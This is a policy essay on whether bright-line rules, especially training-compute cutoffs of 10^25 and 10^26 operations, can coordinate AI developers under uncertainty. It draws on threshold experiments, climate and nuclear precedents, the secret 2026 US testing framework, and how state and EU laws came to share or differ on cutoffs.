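*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, including the buyer. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, every member lost about €15. Before buying, the students announced a target for the group and a pledge for themselves, neither of which was binding.

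With no threshold, a selfish player would buy nothing, since even a cheap chip returns only half its price to the buyer. A known threshold of 150 chips changes this incentive, because if the other nine players have bought 15 each, the tenth must either spend about €6 on the last 15 or lose €15.

Ten groups played each of the game's four versions. In some versions, after the students had bought their chips, a spinning wheel set the size of the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips) or both.

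| What the students did not know | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not harm cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when groups did not know the threshold that triggered it, even though these groups set themselves higher targets. Of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold, 16 bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it. Students also kept their pledges less often. When the threshold was known, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when only the threshold was unknown, 82% bought fewer.

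In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then asked how much uncertainty it takes to cause this collapse. They used the same game with five ranges for the threshold, all centred on 150 chips. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. Suppose the group is on course to buy enough chips to be completely safe, and one player considers buying one fewer. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 10 chips, this raises the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50, so the player should buy the chip. With a range of 20, the expected loss is only €0.75, so a selfish player keeps the money. Buying the chip stops being worthwhile for a selfish player when the range exceeds 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

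| Possible thresholds | Expected loss from buying one chip fewer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 version, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The results for the known threshold and the widest range exactly match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same groups. The new evidence is in the three middle rows, and it fits the prediction well. However, the students played once for small sums, and all ten members of a group had the same resources, whereas AI companies and countries have different resources.

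Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about the threshold would have to be close to zero to remove countries' incentive to do too little. The later experiment put the limit slightly higher, at about 5% either side of the middle value. Uncertainty about AI is much larger. Nobody can say to within a factor of ten how much training compute makes a model dangerous, and there may be no single danger point.

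### Can a legal line have the same effect?

A government can draw a legal line somewhere in the uncertain range, but passing a law doesn't reveal where the danger point is. In the experiment, students who knew the threshold bought 150 chips because stopping at 149 would have cost them €15. If the real threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, announcing a target of 150 would not give them the same reason to reach it.

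A penalty could lead each player to buy 15 chips. Buying that many costs a player €5.25 after returns, so a fine above that amount for buying fewer would make 15 the best choice whatever the rest of the group did. The group would then buy 150 chips and still have a 50% chance of catastrophe, because half of the possible thresholds are higher. To remove the danger, the law would have to require 20 chips each, with a fine above €10.

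A legal line can therefore get people to coordinate even if no one knows where the danger is, as long as crossing it reliably brings a penalty. The line protects them only if it is safe enough, and a safer line needs a larger penalty because it requires a larger sacrifice. Lawmakers should not expect an AI law with a prominent cutoff but no real penalty to match the 80% and 100% success rates of the groups that knew the threshold.

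Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar lesson for treaties, citing the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. A country that expects others to join will want to join too if losing that trade would cost it more than it saves by not complying. The EU has a comparable tool, since developers must meet its rules to offer a model on the European market.

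### The 2 °C target and the 20% enrichment line

The 2 °C target for global warming is the closest well-known example of a precise limit set for an uncertain danger. Carlo and Julia Jaeger, in *Three Views of Two Degrees* (2011), traced it to a marginal remark in an early paper on climate policy and described three ways of understanding it. The target could be the point where catastrophe begins, the temperature at which the costs and benefits of climate policy balance, or a focal point that helps many governments, companies and researchers work towards the same thing. They thought the focal-point view was the best, and on that view the target does not have to be where the danger begins.

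The 2 °C target succeeded as a shared goal, but countries did not do what it required. Negotiators first agreed on a figure in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, which attributed it to "the scientific view" (Barrett and Dannenberg 2013). The pledges under the accord virtually guaranteed that the world would miss the target, according to Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 paper. Negotiators were already discussing 1.5 °C a year after the accord, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 contains both figures.

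Countries might have pledged even less without a target, but the 2 °C limit has a more basic problem. It applies to warming caused by all countries together and does not specify how much each must cut, so each can endorse it and leave the work to the others. A compute cutoff is better in this respect because each developer can tell whether its own training run has crossed it.

The 20% line for uranium has the same advantage. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, and nuclear weapons typically use about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency classes uranium as highly enriched from 20% upwards. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb falls gradually as enrichment rises, with no sudden change at 20%, but below about that level the amount is impractically large. The threshold is a round number close to that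 level, and inspectors can measure whether uranium has reached it.

Reactor designers commonly use fuel enriched to 19.75%. The 20% line succeeds in that they stay below it, but they also take advantage of it by stopping just short. In 2024 a group of specialists that included the physicist Richard Garwin argued in the journal *Science* that the larger quantities of such fuel planned for new reactors could be used in a bomb without further enrichment, and suggested a limit of 10% to 12%. The line also makes a country with 20% enriched uranium seem further from 90% than it is, since reaching 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work.

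Iran's nuclear programme shows that a bright line can do little to stop a country determined to cross it. Iran began enriching uranium to 20% in 2010. It accepted a limit of 3.67% under the 2015 nuclear deal, but returned to 20% in January 2021, after the United States had left the deal, and went to 60% that April. The line still let other governments see clearly what was happening and argue about how to respond.

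Iran's 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment fits the theory of focal points poorly. Nobody would guess that number, yet Iran kept to it for several years because negotiators had written it down, inspectors checked it, and Iran got sanctions relief in return. Salience matters much less when parties can negotiate and verify an agreement. But that agreement took years to negotiate, which supports the premise that agreement on a well-chosen line may come too late.

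### What a misplaced line costs

The premise that convergence is worth the cost of a misplaced line is the hardest to defend in general, because both amounts vary so much. An invented example helps. Suppose a safeguard works only if two companies both apply it to the same models and those models are the dangerous ones. A crude line picks out the right models 70% of the time, and the companies interpret it in the same way 95% of the time. A standard picks out the right models 90% of the time, but the companies interpret it in the same way only 60% of the time. If accuracy and agreement are independent, then

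line: 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665  
standard: 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54

The crude line scores higher than the standard, although it is wrong three times as often. But the result is easy to reverse. If guidance from regulators raised agreement on the standard to 75%, the standard would score 0.675, slightly more than the line. If technical change reduced the line's accuracy below about 57%, the line would score lower than the standard even without that guidance.

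Standards tend to become clearer with use, as officials decide cases and people learn from the decisions. This is why drivers have a fair idea of what "reasonably" means. Frontier AI has so few cases that such decisions will accumulate slowly. This shortage weakens Kaplow's cost argument for bright lines in AI, but it strengthens the coordination argument for them.

A stronger objection is that developers can exploit a line's mistakes. A developer that knows where the line is can build a model just below it, as reactor designers did when they chose 19.75% enrichment, and then describe the model as outside the law's definition of risky. A standard makes this harder because the developer does not know exactly what would be enough. If a risk could kill many people, one dangerous model below the line might do more harm than years of good coordination prevent.

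Defenders of bright lines can answer by treating the cutoff as a presumption. The EU's cutoff already works this way, since the Commission can exempt models above it and include models below it. This keeps a common starting point and allows obvious mistakes to be corrected. The cutoff works as a focal point only if exceptions are rare and the regulator explains them. Otherwise, developers will try to predict the regulator's decisions instead of relying on the cutoff.

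### Discretion without a public line

The United States tried something close to pure discretion with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register, told agencies to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline as 1 August. Developers could take part voluntarily. As the think tank IAPS explains, the government could then test their models, use them for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got access, and help choose those partners. The order also stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

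Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's non-citizen staff. To comply, Anthropic shut down both models for every customer.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. The company said that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find, and that applying the same test to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had every reason to play the problem down.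 Still, a rival could not tell from the letter what it would have to do to avoid the same treatment, because the objection might have been to any jailbreak, to any model with Mythos's hacking ability, or to Anthropic itself, which had been in a legal fight with the Department of Defense since February.

The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. OpenAI had already changed its plans by then, releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the country now had compulsory licensing in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what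 a company had to do to get a licence.

Discretion did produce a kind of coordination, since the obvious step for a developer was now to ask the government before releasing a model. That can restrain companies quickly, but it doesn't help one company predict what another will do, because each conversation is private and the government's answer can change. A developer that holds back a model can't know whether its rival will get permission the following week.

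The testing framework could have provided a common line, but the White House did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported a month later that the companies that had read the rules were large, and that the government had largely left out open-source developers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed in September that the framework was still unpublished.

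The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records on the US AI evaluation framework and received 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House had declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement in September. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the public still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

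A secret threshold can be precise and still fail as a focal point. A company that has read the framework knows what the government wants, but if the government will not say who else has read it, the company cannot assume that its rivals know this too or expect it to comply. Developers who have not seen the framework are more like the students who did not know the threshold, except that a developer can ask the government. A large company with staff in Washington will find that easier than a small open-source team.

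Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. A Center for American Progress article, also by Conner, warns that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested. The article gives no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders who can't see the test can't verify that two companies took the same one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June restriction part of an arbitrary, after-the-fact system, and Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" made through interventions in particular cases. A published line would have given Anthropic and everyone else something to compare the decision with, though it would not have prevented a bad decision.

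Defenders of flexibility reasonably answer that lawmakers cannot write a bright line for an ability they have not foreseen. CSIS says that the administration acted when a model crossed a capability threshold that existing voluntary frameworks "were not designed to anticipate". If the danger is real, a government that waits for a statute could act months too late. Some critics accept this. The Center for American Progress allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks that the June order created the basic structure of a workable system but mistakenly left participation voluntary.

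There is also a reasonable case for keeping parts of a test secret. If the government published its hacking tasks, developers could train models to pass them, and hostile governments could learn which weaknesses American agencies know about. But this is a reason to keep only the tasks secret. The public could still know which kinds of model the framework covers, who decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can appeal, just as an examination board publishes its syllabus and pass mark but keeps the questions secret until the day. The Center for American Progress proposes something similar, a temporary power to restrict models with compulsory disclosure, review by the courts and possibly a congressional override. A developer would still not know in advance whether its model would pass, but it would know what it had to prepare for and that its rivals had to prepare for the same thing.

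## How 10^25 and 10^26 became the legal cutoffs

Most of the public thresholds that governments have set for AI models count training operations, and most use either 10^25 or 10^26. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold on 30 October 2023. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 that December, and the AI Act became law the following year. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but three US states have since put 10^26 into law.

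### Why count operations

Legislators could have based the cutoffs on parameters, users or test scores, but Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available measure, for six reasons. More compute generally means a more capable model, and so a riskier one. Anyone with the model's specifications or the hardware records can easily calculate the total. The developer knows the total before releasing the model and can estimate it before training, because it has to budget for the chips. An outsider can check it, because a company that rents out chips can measure how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. Evasion is difficult, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods will usually get a weaker model. Finally, compute costs money, so a high cutoff spares small companies and universities.

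Of the features Heim and Koessler list, only compute's link with capability concerns danger, and they admit that it is perhaps the most controversial. The other features make compute practical to regulate and suitable for a threshold that companies are supposed to coordinate on. A developer can plan to stay below 10^26, and a regulator can confirm from a cloud provider's records that it did. A test score is harder to plan for, and a developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much weaker.

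Heim and Koessler still want compute used only as a first filter. Regulators in other fields use simple measures the same way. US environmental assessors first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and study the site in depth only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Heim and Koessler would also let a compute cutoff trigger a few precautions, such as protection against theft, as long as the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

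### The executive order

The *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* set three thresholds. The main one covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the cutoff was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order also covered computing clusters in a single data centre that could perform 10^20 operations per second, roughly the low-precision speed of 50,000 H100 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

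A company above the main cutoff had to report to the government its training plans, how it protected the model's parameters, and the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order did not require the company to run those tests or adopt any particular protection. Heim and Koessler expected companies to do both anyway, because an empty report would look irresponsible.

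The numbers were meant to be temporary. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* explains that the Secretary of Commerce had to define which models and clusters the reporting duties covered, and regularly update that definition. The order's figures applied in the meantime and were still in force when President Trump revoked the order.

The biological cutoff had a weaker basis than the general one. Heim and Koessler found little research on whether more compute reliably makes biological models more capable, and pointed out that data quality matters much more for specialised tools, such as those that predict protein shapes. These tools also need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a cutoff low enough to catch them would cover many developers. By July 2024, researchers had estimated that one biological model was above 10^23, while no developer had officially reported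 a model above 10^26.

The Biden administration used 10^26 again in its last days, in January 2025, for a much stricter requirement. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion rule would have required a licence to export the parameters of models above that threshold, unless the developer had already published them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

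### Europe's presumption

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider has to show that a model above the 10^25 cutoff lacks these capabilities, while the Commission has to show that a model below it has them. The Commission's criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, test results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model below the cutoff.

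The Commission's 2025 guidelines added a lower threshold of 10^23 operations. A model trained with more than that normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must then keep technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy, among other basic duties.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

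### California, New York and Illinois

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, while the executive order was still in force. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figures.

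In 2024 the cost test added little, because 10^26 operations already cost $104 million by Clark's estimate. But as computing got cheaper, the test would have gradually raised the cutoff without anyone amending the law. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, after two years a developer would need about 1.9 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million. The bill's inflation adjustment would have raised the cutoff slightly further.

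SB 1047 would have required the developer of a model above its cutoff to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, be able to shut the model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred the developer from releasing the model if it posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous, and he called for rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

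A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 cutoff but much lighter duties. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), every developer above the cutoff must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Pairing the old cutoff with milder duties is close to what Heim and Koessler recommended for such a crude measure.

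New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that this version combined 10^26 operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million, much as SB 1047 had. It also covered cheaper models made by distillation, which CSIS suggests was probably because of concern about the Chinese company DeepSeek. Governor Hochul complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to amend it. The amendments, which became law in March 2026, removed the cost test and the distillation clause and adopted California's definitions.

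Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits.

| Text | Compute cutoff (operations) | Added test | Main consequence | Status in December 2026 |
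|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data; clusters at 10^20 per second | None | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion rule | 10^26, unpublished parameters only | None | Export licence | Withdrawal announced May 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25, as a presumption | None | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force |
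| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 for general-purpose models; one-third of the original's compute for modifications | Type of output | Documentation and copyright policy | In use |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Cost above $100 million; $10 million for fine-tuning | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits, ban on unreasonably risky releases | Vetoed September 2024 |
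| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Published safety framework, incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | As in California, plus registration with the state | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | As in California, plus independent audits | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties follow in 2028 |

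### Where the numbers came from

The executive order does not explain why it used 10^26. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the threshold arbitrary at the time. The order's drafters may have had good reasons that they did not put in the text.

The compute used to train the largest models explains much of the choice of cutoffs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The European cutoff of 10^25 is the power of ten just below that figure, and the American cutoff of 10^26 is the one just above. Heim and Koessler describe the AI Act as aimed at models already at the frontier, and the order as aimed at models beyond it, which might have abilities nobody had seen before. They report that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At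 that rate, developers would take about 14 months to get from GPT-4 to 10^26, so the American cutoff gave the government a little time to prepare.

The recitals of the AI Act, which set out its reasoning, justify the use of compute in general but not the European cutoff of 10^25. The Commission explained that figure when negotiators reached their deal in December 2023. It said that the cutoff captured the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood well enough what such models could do. This is a reason for caution about the newest models, whatever their size, but it doesn't show that danger begins at 10^25.

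California's legislators and their allies justified the scope of their bills mainly in terms of which companies would be covered. A representative of one of SB 1047's sponsors said that the bill's definition was meant for "a very narrow group of developers", according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The findings at the start of SB 53 mention the need to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The 10^26 cutoff served this purpose well, because a training run of that size cost about $100 million. Clark predicted that the lower European cutoff would require the EU to regulate far more companies than it anticipated, because many had already spent more than $10 million on a run.

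California's legislators were aware of the AI Act's 10^25 threshold when they chose 10^26. An expert group that Newsom appointed after his veto had advised against relying on any single metric and pointed to the AI Act, which combines its compute presumption with other criteria. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes this advice and says that the bill drew inspiration from the AI Act, but doesn't explain why the bill's cutoff is ten times higher.

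### Copying or convergence?

The 10^26 threshold may have spread only because the people drafting AI laws read the earlier texts, all of which were available to them. Schelling's respondents, by contrast, chose Grand Central Station without seeing each other's answers.

The wording suggests that California first copied the 10^26 cutoff from the executive order. SB 1047 and SB 53 both repeat the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. A drafter could choose 10^26 independently because it is a round number, but would be unlikely to choose the same phrase as well. SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster also repeats the order's 10^20 operations per second and its requirement for network links of over 100 gigabits per second. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the bill's compute thresholds as adapted from the order.

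The drafters kept the number that was easiest to defend as a boundary around the largest companies. They left a separate cutoff for biological models out of both California bills, even though both bills address harms from biological weapons.

Many of the same people also worked on several of these texts. CSIS attributes the similarities between American and European rules to "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and campaign groups advised different governments between 2023 and 2025. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write the report of Newsom's expert group and was a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Agreement between laws is weaker evidence of a focal point if the same advisers helped write them.

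New York's behaviour is harder to explain as simple copying. Its legislators had already passed their own definition and then replaced it with California's. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) finds the scope of the two laws identical apart from an exemption for universities and a requirement that the model have some connection with New York. Yet New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, against California's 15 days, and a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations, against $1 million. Its legislators therefore chose to match California on which developers to cover even though they were willing to differ on how strictly to treat them.

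Illinois seems to have had a similar motive. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the state's law as part of a push for a state-led national framework in the absence of a federal one. A state with that aim has a reason to choose whatever line it expects other states to use, which is how a focal point works. California wrote the same consideration into SB 53. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, taking account of thresholds in federal law and international standards. It must also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

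New York's and California's legislatures both passed bills with a 10^26 cutoff after President Trump had revoked the order that first gave the number legal force. This suggests that legislators valued the number as a precedent, whatever they thought of its source, though inertia is also part of the explanation. SB 1047 had introduced the number in California almost a year before the revocation, and the bill's supporters had argued on a California State Senate page that the state should act partly because the order's future was in doubt. When Wiener returned with SB 53, he could reuse the existing definition, and there was no competing American number.

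The states' shared rule therefore looks like a convention in Lewis's sense. It began with copying, and the states now have some reason to keep it because the others do. A Massachusetts bill has the same compute and revenue thresholds, but a Michigan bill departs from them and uses only spending thresholds, covering developers that spend more than $5 million on a model's compute and $100 million on computing over a year.

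None of this shows that the cutoff coordinates AI companies. From January 2025 until SB 53 took effect a year later, 10^26 had no legal force for models released in the United States. Epoch's list of models above the line, as CSIS reports it, consists of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, all released during that year. Nobody had asked the companies to stop at 10^26, so they were not breaking an understanding, but their releases give no sign that the number influenced developers once the duties were gone. The state laws will not test for coordination either, because they require companies above the line to publish and report, which a company can do regardless of where its rivals stop.

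### Why Europe chose differently

The EU set its threshold at 10^25, ten times lower than the order's 10^26. CSIS says that the order's figure had become a benchmark for the AI Act's negotiators, who were working on their chapter about frontier models at around the same time. If 10^26 had been an obvious common answer, the EU would have been the most likely place for it to spread. The first question in the test for focal points is whether an equally prominent rival exists, and by that standard neither number qualifies as a transatlantic line.

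The disagreement has lasted partly because a company can easily obey both laws at once. Any model above 10^26 is also above 10^25, so a developer that sells in both the EU and the US has European duties for a wider range of models. The EU and the American states want different things, and their legislators have little reason to compromise when the mismatch causes so little trouble. A 2026 proposal for an American cutoff at 10^25 would align the two, but the states have so far kept the higher figure.

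### A draft treaty with lower limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, rejects both numbers. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the limits in its draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Developers would need advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and an international body could monitor or pause the work. People could keep using existing models but could not give them more than 10^23 operations of further training.

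These limits are far below the compute used to train the leading models. By MIRI's estimates, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would prohibit another training run of that size. A run at the legal maximum would cost around a million dollars. MIRI doesn't think existing models are dangerous in the sense it cares about. It argues that nobody knows how much compute would produce a superintelligence, and that developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability, so a limit that looks safe during negotiations might no longer be safe when the treaty takes effect.

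Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should have higher cutoffs. MIRI combines an outright ban with a cutoff of 10^24, much lower than any government has used for its strictest requirements. The difference comes from which mistake they fear more. A reporting law that covers too many models wastes some effort, but MIRI thinks a treaty that misses one superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. MIRI admits that its cutoff is a gamble.

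Practical limits also affected the choice. The treaty would let people keep unmonitored groups of chips equivalent to up to 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 operations, long enough that inspectors might notice. MIRI set the lower threshold at 10^22 so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

The draft is weak evidence of what governments expect of each other, since no government has adopted it and MIRI says it is not attached to the exact figures. It does show that 10^26 stands out mainly to people who want to know which companies should file reports, because people who want to stop superintelligence choose a different point on the same scale. MIRI still chose powers of ten, as most of Schelling's respondents did. People who disagree about much else now agree on measuring models in operations and setting thresholds at powers of ten, and their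 choice of exponent depends largely on what they want the threshold to do.

California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, the day the New York and Illinois laws take effect. If California then changed its cutoff, the response of the other two states would test the agreement among them better than the spread of a shared text does. Following California would show that they value a common cutoff more than the number 10^26 itself.

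## How compute cutoffs stop tracking risk

A cutoff of 10^26 operations stays the same until a legislature changes it, but the models above and below it change every year. Better training methods let developers build very capable models below the cutoff, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets lead to unremarkable models above it. Developers can also arrange their work to stay under it. As these effects grow, a company learns less about danger when a rival crosses the cutoff, and has less reason to care whether the rival respects it.

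### The same ability from less computation

Algorithmic efficiency is the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Better-chosen training text contributes to it, as do mixture-of-experts designs. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g every year, a capability that takes C operations now will take

C / g^t

after t years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put g at about 6. At that rate, what took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23, three years later. If g is only 3, it takes 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24. The table also gives the number of H100 chips that could do the work in 100 days, at the speed Clark assumed in his cost estimate.

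| Years later | Operations needed (sixfold a year) | Chips | Operations needed (threefold a year) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 14,600 | 10^26 | 14,600 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2,400 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4,900 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 400 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 70 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 540 |

At the faster rate, a project that needed a large data centre needs about 70 chips three years later. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used only about twice the EU's cutoff of 10^25 operations. Even at the threefold rate, developers could in theory have matched GPT-4 with less compute than the cutoff within eight months, before EU negotiators agreed on it that December.

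To estimate g, researchers need a measure of capability that stays useful for several years, but most benchmarks don't last that long. Ho and colleagues address this by combining benchmarks on a single scale. Suppose models A and B were tested on an old benchmark, and models B and C on a harder new one. B's two results show how much harder the new benchmark is, so the researchers can compare A and C without a shared test. With enough overlaps, they can give every model a capability score and every benchmark a difficulty score. They can then compare how much compute was needed by models that reached the same capability score at different dates.

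The result is quite uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by Ho and other colleagues, measured capability by errors in predicting text. It found that the compute needed to reach a given error rate halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Its range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to factors of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. If the factor is 1.8, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would take 1.7 × 10^25 after three years, about 36 times as much as if the factor is 6.

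The gains may also depend on the size of the training run, which a single yearly rate would not capture. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help large runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, mixture-of-experts makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. The formula above assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If many of the gains appear only in large runs, a developer with 70 chips will not get the full 216-fold saving, and dangerous capabilities will spread to small developers more slowly than the table implies. Large developers, whose models are near 10^26 operations, would still get most of the benefit.

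### Frontier models under 10^26

Anthropic provided direct evidence on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took "considerably less", according to the passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, so they are not low merely because Anthropic left out a stage that California's law counts.

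Kaplan attributes the growth in capabilities in recent years mainly to algorithmic progress. McCandlish gave the same account on X, as the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報) reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Kaplan also thinks compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both statements can be true because a company needs a great deal of compute to find better methods, but experiments that contribute only knowledge do not count towards a model's total. A company can therefore depend heavily on compute while the total for each finished model stays modest.

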